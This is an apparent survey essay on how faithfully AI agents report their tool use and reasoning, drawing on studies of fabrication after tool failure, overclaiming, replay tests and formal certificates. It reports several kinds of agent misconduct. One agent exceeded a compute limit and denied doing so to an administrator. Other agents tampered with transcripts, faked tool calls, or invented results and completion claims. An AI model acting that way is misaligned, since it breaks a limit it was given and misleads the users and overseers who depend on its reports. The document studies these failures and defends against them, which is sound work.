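Experiments can reveal causes that a reader would be unlikely to guess. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min", but only once in 30 attempts after they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers also found unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary prompts, without planting hints to provoke it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible account should count as an explanation of a decision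 only if evidence distinguishes it from a rationalization.

These findings matter most when the user asks how the agent reached its answer. If the user asks why the four rules clash, a valid argument from the rules is a good answer, even if the solver found the contradiction another way. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned. So for questions about the rules, certificates and prose conflict very little. The risk is that the user accepts an argument too long for them to check because it sounds convincing.

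### Limiting the explanation to claims that pass a check

Testing the claims in an explanation before the user sees it can reduce that risk. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tried this with explanations of how game-playing programs choose their actions. Their system, FAX, splits a draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the game state and running the program. It then removes or rewrites refuted claims. If a test is inconclusive, it omits the claim or marks it as uncertain.

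To score an explanation, another model used it to predict the program's actions in new situations. A language model without this process wrote explanations that scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14 percent of the predictions based on them were right. FAX raised this to 46 percent, still less than half, with almost no loss of fluency. When the model reflected on its draft without testing the claims, only 18 percent of predictions were right, so the improvement seems to come from the tests.

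Claims about a solver's result can have much firmer support. For the two features, an agent could limit itself to sentences like these:

| Sentence | Support |
|---|---|
| "These four rules cannot all hold." | a proof that the checker accepts |
| "Every one of the four is needed for the clash." | four settings, each breaking only one rule |
| "If you drop 'never both', you can switch both on." | the setting with x and y on |
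| "Dropping 'never both' is your best option." | none, because it depends on what the user values |

The agent can still offer the last sentence as a suggestion, but should label it as one. The wording can also be wrong, as in the Hitori example. Templates filled in from the checked results would avoid most of these errors. Templates are less pleasant to use than a conversation, but people who used them to plan the family's afternoon did about as well as those who talked to a language model.

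## How often agents misreport what their tools did

An agent can word its reply clearly and still misstate what its tools did. What exactly is false determines whether a receipt or a certificate could expose the error. Suppose a user asks an agent to check with a solver whether the feature rules for 40 products are consistent:

| What is false | Example |
|---|---|
| The call never happened | No solver ran, but the agent writes, "I ran the solver on all 40." |
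| The call failed, but the agent asserts a value | The solver ran out of time, but the agent reports "unsatisfiable". |
| The report covers more than the agent did | The agent tested 12 products and writes that it tested them all. |
| A true step does not prove the stated outcome | The formulas loaded without errors, so the agent writes that the rules are consistent. |

Some researchers count these errors per reply, some per report, and some only among tasks that went wrong, so their rates can't be combined. The errors can occur without an attacker or a trick question. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave agents routine office and customer-service tasks and found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did.

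### Tool calls that never happened

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury and colleagues, published by the research lab Transluce in April 2025, found that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI acknowledged the tendency that August in its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI wrote that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it had not.

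OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' reasoning for deception in conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8 percent of responses from o3 and 2.1 percent from the reasoning version of GPT-5. These figures cover every kind of deception, not just invented tool calls, and about one flag in five was wrong in OpenAI's validation.

Newer models still occasionally misreport what their tools did. Forkast, a news site, reports an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when it had not been. Requiring receipts would expose the false claim, because there would be no record of the computation. A checked proof would establish that the equation is correct, whether or not the computation took place.

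Agents also deny tool calls they made. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. The agent had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue its goal, so the test shows that such denials can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. A receipt for the change would contradict the agent's account, but only if the checker searches the whole log and not just the receipts the agent cites. A certificate would not help here because the agent lied about an action.

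A log is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation during which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. METR, an independent evaluator, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Signed receipts are meant to prevent this kind of forgery.

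### Failed calls reported as results

When a tool returns nothing usable, an agent should say so. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents do, using 1,024 questions about fictional companies' internal systems. Each question asks for an exact value, such as the balance of a particular account. The model has to call a tool, which returns the same unusable result however often the model calls it.

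Suppose the tool reports success but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". An honest agent says that the service returned an unreadable value. Sethi and colleagues count three other replies as dishonest:

- The agent invents a balance, such as $4,182.30.
- The agent repeats the garbled text as if it were the balance.
- The agent blames a restriction that doesn't exist, for example by saying that it can't access account balances, which is exactly what the tool is for.

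The main analysis covers 688 questions. Sethi and colleagues set the other 336 aside because those asked for something the tool did not offer, so a refusal on those grounds could be truthful. With a typical prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.10 percent of replies were dishonest. Nearly all of these stated a value, and only one of the 97 gave a false excuse. The result depended heavily on how the tool had failed:

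| Result the model received | Status reported by the tool | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | success | 45.3% |
| Garbled value | success | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | success | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | success | 14.0% |
| No data | success | 8.1% |
| Output cut off before the value | success | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

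The model honestly reported every failure that the tool signalled with an error. It made nearly all its mistakes when it had to notice the failure itself. The overall figure of 14.10 percent therefore depends on the mix of failure types, which Sethi and colleagues included in equal numbers. It would be lower where most failures are timeouts.

The published rates count both replies that repeat a placeholder and replies that invent a value as fabrications, so the 45.3 percent is also less alarming than it looks. A user who reads "The balance is [REDACTED]" will probably notice that something went wrong, but an invented balance such as "$4,182.30" gives the user no reason to suspect a problem.

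The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025, and the judge that labelled its replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family. Models tend to rate output like their own more highly, so the judge may have been too lenient. One person checked a sample of 30 replies and agreed with the judge on 94 percent of those within the tools' scope, which is reassuring, but the sample was small. Three other models showed the same pattern, with higher rates for the smaller ones, so stronger models may well do better. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

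A clear error message may not stop every model from misreporting. OpenAI tested o3 on browsing questions with tools that it says were disabled or returned error codes. The GPT-5 system card classifies 61 percent of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11 percent for GPT-5's reasoning version. These results may differ from Sethi and colleagues' zero because a model can try to answer a browsing question from memory, but it has no memory of a fictional bank account.

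A receipt would expose the invented balance, because $4,182.30 does not appear in the recorded output. It would not expose a repeated placeholder or an outdated value, since both match the record. Recording only whether the call succeeded would not help either, because the tool reported success in six of the eight kinds of failure. No certificate exists for a bank balance, but if a solver times out and the agent reports "unsatisfiable" anyway, requiring a certificate would catch a wrong verdict.

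### Making the model declare a failure

Sethi and colleagues added a simple instruction to begin each answer with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose the second whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The share of dishonest replies fell from 14.10 to 0.87 percent. On individual questions, 92 replies changed from dishonest to honest and one changed from honest to dishonest.

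Telling the model to verify the output, without naming a way to report failure, worked less well. This instruction reduced the rate to 6.54 percent when added to the original instruction and to 4.51 percent when used in its place. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the status-line instruction also lists examples of unusable output, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. That list closely matches the failures in the benchmark and may explain part of the improvement.

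The same instruction helped less in prompts from existing frameworks. Dishonest replies fell from 28.29 to 6.09 percent with the CrewAI prompt, from 13.41 to 3.56 percent with the LlamaIndex prompt, and from 12.06 to 5.81 percent with the smolagents prompt.

A program can also read the status line and stop a failed result before anyone uses it. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its reply was honest more than 99.6 percent of the time. When it left out the line, it fabricated a value in nearly half the cases, so a missing line is also a warning. However, the model writes the line, so it is the agent's claim rather than evidence like a receipt. Every call in the benchmark failed, so the experiment did not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result.

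Another option is to change the tools so that they return an error when a result is unusable. Sethi and colleagues expect this to work, given how honestly the model reported errors that the tools signalled, but they leave it to future research.

Developers can also train models to report failure. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have disobeyed instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.

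### Reports that cover more than the agent did

Agents also overstate how much they have done even when every tool works. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure this with five tasks that each require an agent to review a set of files: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files always fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so every review was feasible.

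Smyth and colleagues used the record of tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read on the basis of a single line found only in that file. They tested twelve models in 1,140 runs, and in 67.9 percent of the runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. A separate model then compared the agent's report with the list of files read. In 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap.

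The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which shows what users would have missed:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The difference came from unread code, not from the false claims themselves. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 percent when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that falsely claimed a complete review, but their users knew the review was incomplete and could look further.

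All twelve models misled users in most of their incomplete reviews, from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were no more honest about gaps in their reviews. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models after it had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure in training, yet 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. That training concerned impossible tasks, and its effect may not carry over to tasks that are possible but long.

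These rates were measured on demanding reviews, so they don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files with evidence spread across them, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between developers. Still, the central measurement is hard to dispute, because it is based on which text reached the model.

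Many agents can split a long job among subagents, which are copies of a model that each do part of it and report back. This could help if agents skip files because the job is too long for one agent. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times on the same tasks, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Agents were more likely to read every file when they had subagents. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share of misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100 percent for the GPT models.

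Agents with subagents explicitly claimed that half of their incomplete reviews were complete, probably partly because the main agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. However, subagents completed some reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, so the incomplete reviews by agents with and without subagents may not be equally difficult, which weakens the comparison.

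Other tasks produce fewer false claims. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. Nine of 61 reports claimed completions that the records contradicted. The records did not contradict any of the reports that admitted partial failure. Some of the agents they built also made false reports. When coding agents added features to existing software, 13 of the 33 resulting agents reported outcomes that their own logs or data contradicted. One declared its run complete after leaving four of five required kinds of output empty.

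Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to overclaiming. If the reviewer who scores a model's work sees only the final report, a confident claim of completion may score higher than an honest account of a gap. A model could also learn to claim completion on training tasks so easy that it always finishes them, then keep making that claim when the work becomes tedious. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test either.

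A full set of receipts would expose unread files by allowing the same comparison that Smyth and colleagues made. The checker also needs receipts for the subagents' calls and a list of the files the user wanted reviewed. If it only checks the claims in the report, it will miss agents that skip files without mentioning it. Even with all of these records, a receipt for opening a file doesn't show that the agent read all of it. Among the runs that read something from every file, 17.8 percent covered less than half of the lines.

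When an agent uses a solver and claims to have ruled out every setting of the features, a certificate can confirm the claim, because a proof with a missing case fails the check. No certificate can show that a code review was thorough, since no formal statement covers every defect a reviewer should notice.

### True steps that do not prove the outcome

Many misleading reports describe work that the agent really did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects and compared them with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent) and three or more in 57.

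This is the best evidence here about everyday use, since the researchers did not design the tasks. But the developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical, and abandoned sessions may be missing. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. They did not count a claim as false if the records were insufficient to settle it, so the true share of false claims could be higher.

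To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected:

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending tasks, but the folder contains 10. |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | The agent reports that a fix is live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version. |
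| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent writes "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for silence without having isolated the cause. |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims contain several errors. They also overrepresent errors that users can notice, such as a program that still crashes, because users may never challenge a wrong explanation of a bug that has gone away.

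Of the claims that overstated success, 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In another case, the agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code ran but discarded every command because each block of commands began with a comment.

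Receipts do little against this kind of error. A receipt for the plugin test would be genuine, and it might make the false conclusion more convincing by showing that a test had passed. A certificate would help only if somebody had formally stated what "starts normally" means for the real program, which is rarely practical. Receipts would work better against some of the other errors. A recorded folder listing would contradict the count of 14, and a health-check record that names the software version would show that the check covered the wrong version.

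Yang and colleagues suggest that reports state exactly what each check established and what remains unverified. For the plugin, the agent could have written that the test with the stand-in had passed and that startup in the real program was still untested.

They also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the work record. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. The detector can check claims that neither receipts nor certificates cover, but it gives a judgment rather than a proof, and it can use only what is in the record.

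### When the tool's own wording misleads

Sometimes the agent repeats its tool's output accurately and the user is still misinformed. An AI research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York searches a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When it looked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched. The tool fetched at most 20, and its output didn't indicate the limit.

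Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested how much such wording matters. Three models from different developers answered questions from the tool's output, which came either in misleading wording or in a corrected version that disclosed the missing facts. The underlying search result was the same. The table gives the share of answers that contained a false or unsupported claim:

| What the misleading wording left out | Misleading wording | Corrected wording |
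|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries chose cases known to cause trouble and allowed only one tool result per answer, while real agents can search again, so these rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in practice. The corrected wording also included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the added facts may not account for the whole improvement.

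Having a second model check the answer does not solve the problem if that model sees the same output. For the first three kinds of omission, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers and had three models judge whether the tool's output supported each one. The models accepted the false answers all 90 times with the misleading wording and rejected them all 90 times with the corrected wording.

Jeffries also took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and varied what the reviewing models knew and what they had to decide. Asking whether an answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, did not help by itself. Supplying the missing facts reduced acceptance from 96 to 61 percent. With both changes, the models rejected every false answer, so they could spot the errors but had lacked the information to do so.

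A receipt would not have exposed the missing documents, because it would have correctly recorded 20 results, which matches an answer of 20. It could help only if the software also recorded the limit and the total number of matches. No certificate exists for the contents of this archive. A certificate for a solver's verdict does avoid the problem, because the checker verifies the proof without relying on the tool's description of the result.

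Better wording hardly reduced the errors with identifiers. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and nearly every document number is also the number of some unrelated scan. When users asked for a scan number and the output contained only a document number, agents usually gave the document number, even when the output labelled it as one. In the live system, an agent had cited a document number as a scan number, which produced a working reference to the wrong item. A receipt for fetching that item would also have been genuine. Jeffries recommends that the software check which kind of number it receives and reject a document number where a scan number belongs.

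## Whether the answer depended on the tool's output

An agent can call a tool, report its output accurately and still mislead the user about where the answer came from. Suppose the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the two product features and the agent writes, "The solver showed that no setting works." The receipt confirms the call and the verdict. But a language model can work through four short rules by itself, and it might have written the same sentence whatever the solver returned. The agent would then be wrong to credit the solver, even though the answer is right. Comparing the reply with the log would not reveal this error, although it does catch many false reports of tool calls.

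### Changing one result and running the agent again

Saying that the answer came from the solver implies that a different verdict would have led to a different answer. A researcher can test this by restoring the session to the moment the solver replied, changing the reply and letting the model continue. For the two features, the new reply might be "satisfiable, with x on and y off". If the agent still writes that no setting works, its answer probably did not come from the verdict. But the agent may have tried the setting and rightly rejected it because it breaks "x needs y", so the test can show whether an answer follows the tool's output without showing whether it should.

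*Project Ariadne* (2026) writes such a change as do(sₖ = s′ₖ), which replaces step k of the agent's reasoning with s′ₖ. The model then generates all later steps afresh, so they may diverge from the original run. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to search by deleting one of the ten documents a search returned and replaying the session from that point.

Because models sample their output, a replay can end differently even when nothing has been edited. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which edits an agent's actions, therefore adds a placebo, in which it replays the original action and lets the model continue with fresh samples. If an agent's answer changed in 30 of 100 edited replays and in 25 of 100 placebo replays, the edit would account for only about 5 of the 30 changes.

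### Edited checklists and program traces

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models on four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer, so each edit to that result has exactly one correct consequence. The tasks were grading chemistry answers with a checklist, judging a claim from answers to yes-or-no questions, checking a statement against a table with a query, and predicting a program's output from a trace of its variables.

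In the grading task, the grade is the number of checklist items marked true. For one student's answer, a model marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one "true" to "false", left the student's answer unchanged, and asked for the grade again. The model answered 6, which matches the edited checklist.

Let m be the model's checklist, y its grade and C(m) the grade that the rule gives for m. An asterisk marks the same things after the edit. The two measures are:

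- F_ID, the share of cases in which y = C(m)
- F_Strong, the share of cases in which y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*)

The example counts towards both measures. If the model had stayed with 7 after the edit, the example would have counted only towards F_ID. In another example, a model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. The paper describes that checklist as supporting a 6, but the counting rule gives 4, so the example counts towards neither measure. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two true items, the model answered 2.

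On three of the four tasks, F_Strong was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points below F_ID, so many answers that agreed with the intermediate result did not depend on it. On the table task the gap was only about 7 points, but the models' answers agreed with their own queries in just 29 percent of cases to begin with.

The program traces suggest one reason for the gap. A short function adds 1 to x, stores the result as y and returns twice y. For x = 3, the trace shows y = 4 and the answer is 8. If the 4 is changed to a 7, the trace implies 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably gone back to the function, which is sensible but means it isn't using the trace. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own trace in 74 percent of cases, but they matched both before and after the edit in only 16 percent. On the grading task, where the grade comes from counting the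 items, the three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. Models seem to depend less on an intermediate result when they can solve the problem without it. If this also holds for solver results, the claim "the solver showed this" is most doubtful for small problems like the one with two features.

Stronger instructions had mixed effects. Somov and colleagues told the models that someone might have edited the intermediate result and that it outranked all other evidence. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking.

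### Handing the final rule to a tool

Somov and colleagues then had a program apply the rule. The model passed its checklist to the program, whose return value counted as the answer. After the edit in the grading example, the model had to send the program a list with six true items, and the program would return 6.

This nearly closed the gap. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of eight models and four tasks, and on fact-checking it was 3 points or less for every model. The exceptions were small models. On grading, the gap was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 points for Falcon-3 3B. The researchers attribute this partly to difficulty in writing a correct tool call. The smallest Llama model failed on the program traces.

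Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because the models had difficulty applying the rule, not because they disregarded the intermediate result. For the program traces, they conclude that the larger models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool call prevented this. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot fully separate them, because the tool both did the calculation and took the final decision away from the model.

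The experiment also stopped at the program's return value, so it did not test whether a model would report that value correctly to the user or override it. For an agent with a solver, the experiment corresponds to sending the solver the right formula and getting a verdict back.

With the rule handed over, average accuracy fell from 59 to 50 percent on fact-checking, from 49 to 28 percent on tables and from 40 to 30 percent on program traces, and barely changed on grading. Failed tool calls may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that a model can no longer ignore a faulty checklist or query and answer correctly anyway. Similarly, an agent that always follows its solver will be wrong whenever a mistake in its formula changes the verdict.

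All twelve models are open, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the figures may not apply to current reasoning models.

Developers can also use a formula to make the answer depend on the tool's output. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for chest X-rays whose software updates its estimate p by the rule p ← (1 − α)p + αe, where e is the tool's score and α is a fixed weight. A different score always changes the updated estimate, unless α is zero. Masking the image region that the agent had used made its predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the region contained useful information.

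### When models overrule a correct result

Models sometimes get the right result from a tool but give a different answer. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, call this "Tool Ignored". One of their examples asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned 17, but the model reasoned its way to 18 and answered 18. That can't be the minimum, because where x² = 16, y is −1 and the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17.

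Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to combine mathematical reasoning with code. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output. In more than half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning instead of the tool's output. In a closer analysis of four models on four sets of problems, "Tool Ignored" made up at least 15 percent of the errors for every model on every set.

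That is a share of wrong answers only, and a language model assigned the labels behind it. The models tested were also fairly small. Still, a user who sees the code and its output in the log of such a run would naturally attribute the answer to them.

The researchers reduced the problem by measuring the model's confidence in the code it had written. When confidence was high, their software prompted the model to trust the output. Otherwise, it prompted the model to reconsider its reasoning. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model.

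### When a tool's output replaces a correct answer

The opposite error, adopting a tool's wrong answer, may be just as serious. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what three kinds of tool returned to 14 models. On questions the models could answer correctly without the tool, they adopted a plausible wrong answer in 56.4 percent of cases for web search, 26.8 percent for summaries by another language model and 33.5 percent for code. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after seeing altered search results. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, wrong search results replaced 33 to 40 percent of correct answers.

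The models' reasoning shows that they sometimes noticed the conflict. Two Qwen models mentioned the correct value in 64 to 73 percent of the runs where they then reported the code's wrong output. Across search and code, only 4.2 percent of answers that adopted a wrong result warned the user. Saying "the code returned this" would be true in these runs, since the answer did come from the tool, but telling the user about the conflict would have been more helpful.

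Six models adopted wrong calculations in 40.2 percent of cases when the code tool returned them, but in 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the model could call tools, so the tool's authority may not explain the whole difference. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the first rate from 40.2 to 30.4 percent without making them less accurate when the tool was right.

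In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misleading tool is worse than no tool. They kept the instructions and available actions the same and varied only what the tool returned. The older model Qwen2.5-7B solved 83 percent of school mathematics problems when its calculator returned correct results, 52 percent when it returned nothing useful and 14 percent when it returned misleading results. In a separate test with search, the model's performance largely recovered when correct results followed an early misleading one.

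Even a correct tool result can lead a model away from a correct answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. One option gave both 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85, 3), and the model initially gave this correct option a probability of 0.99. Python confirmed that both parts were right. The model then switched to the option with only the number, because it seemed more direct.

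Zhao and colleagues found that such harm was concentrated where the model started out confident. When its initial belief in the correct answer was stronger than the support it got from the tool, 15.2 percent of cases changed from right to wrong, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise. Chance alone would produce some difference, because high confidence in a correct answer has more room to decrease. But when they shuffled the changes among similar cases, only about 10 percent went from right to wrong, so chance does not seem to explain all of it.

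These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues. A model can reject a correct tool result on one problem and accept a wrong one on the next. It is therefore hard to predict from the model alone whether its answer depends on the tool, and an answer that does depend on it can still be wrong.

### Separating the call from what it returned

A tool call can change an answer even when its output contributes nothing. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. In one test, the researchers replaced the crop with random noise. When asked what a glove was made of, the model DeepEyes guessed rubber and requested an enlarged crop. After receiving the noise, it wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material that matches the appearance of rubber".

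To separate the two effects, the researchers measured the model's margin, which is the probability it gives the correct option minus the probability of the strongest wrong one. They measured it before a call, after the requested crop, and after an unrelated crop of the same shape. The model's reasoning and request stayed the same in both versions. If g is the margin, then

Visual Evidence Gain = (g_requested − g_before) − (g_unrelated − g_before)

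The starting margin cancels, so the gain is simply the difference that the content of the crop made. These are the averages for three models on a set of 191 questions about fine details:

| Model | Change in margin, requested crop | Change in margin, unrelated crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Runs classed as "Calling Without Looking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 72.8% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 34.6% |
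| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 70.7% |

For DeepEyes, an unrelated crop produced almost nine tenths of the improvement, so comparing the margin before and after the call would have greatly exaggerated how much information the model got from the picture.

"Calling Without Looking" covers runs in which the margin was already above 0.95 before the first call, or in which no crop added as much as 0.01. Qwen3-VL-8B has both the largest gain and a high share of such runs because it was already nearly certain before 64 percent of its calls, which then added almost nothing, while its other calls added 0.55 on average. A call to confirm a confident answer isn't necessarily a mistake, but the answer did not come from the crop. About a fifth of this model's runs used the tool effectively, and they accounted for the entire 6.9-point gain in accuracy from having the tool.

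Wang and colleagues also replaced every crop in a run with an unrelated one. DeepEyes was about as accurate as before, while Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 30.4 percent. Much of that fall occurred because the model often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting another until it ran out of calls without answering. When the researchers made it answer at that point, accuracy was 73.0 percent. A large drop after tampering can therefore reflect an agent's attempts to fix the problem as well as its dependence on the missing information.

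The audit covers only cropping and enlarging. Measuring the margin requires access to the model's probabilities, but anyone who controls what a tool returns can replace its output and see whether the answer changes.

### Claims that a certificate supports

An accepted certificate proves that the four feature rules conflict, however the agent reached its answer. The user therefore doesn't need to know whether that answer depended on the solver. The agent could still contradict the checked verdict in its reply, unless software computes the conclusion from the verdict.

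When an agent writes "The solver showed this," it also makes a claim about how it reached its answer, which the certificate cannot support. The agent can avoid that claim by writing, "A checker accepted a proof that these four rules cannot all hold." Crediting the solver with the agent's answer requires replaying that session with other verdicts and with a placebo. Average rates from a benchmark cannot establish whether the answer depended on the solver's output in a particular session. Even a replay may be inconclusive if the model had also reached the answer independently, because removing either source of support might not change the answer.

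An answer can also depend on a tool's output even when that output does not establish that the answer is correct. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models on competition math problems that code helps with but is not enough to solve. Access to Python raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 points, but the models' reasoning became less coherent because they substituted the output for an argument. Replacing the output might well change such an answer, but it would still be an overstatement to say "the code showed this."

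A bank balance or the result of an archive search comes with no certificate to check. The user's reason for believing the answer is that it came from the tool, so it matters a great deal whether it did.

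## Whether the certified formula states the user's question

Suppose the user with two features gives only three rules: at least one feature is on, y needs x, and the two are never on together. The agent misreads "y needs x" as "x and y go together" and writes two clauses for it, x ∨ ¬y and ¬x ∨ y. The user's rule requires only the first. Adding the second produces the four contradictory clauses from the earlier example. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", the checker accepts the same two-line proof, and the agent reports that no setting works. But turning x on and y off satisfies every rule the user gave.

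The harm a mistranslation does depends on the verdict. An added rule can cause a false "unsatisfiable", as it does here, but not a false "satisfiable", because a setting that obeys the longer list also obeys the user's own rules. A missing rule can cause a false "satisfiable", but not a false "unsatisfiable", because if the shorter list is contradictory, so is the full one. The false "unsatisfiable" is more dangerous because it comes with no setting to try.

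### How often translations go wrong

In an early measurement, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*) had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translate 150 competition problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. They judged 38 of the translations perfect. The model often failed to match an ordinary phrase, such as "the greatest possible value", with the right formal definition.

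Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed, even if its meaning is wrong. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted translations of only 57.7 percent of the 227 as faithful to the original meaning. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected.

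In one example, the textbook says that a nonempty set of invertible matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. When translating this into Lean, the agent left out the condition that the matrices are invertible. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions. That set doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

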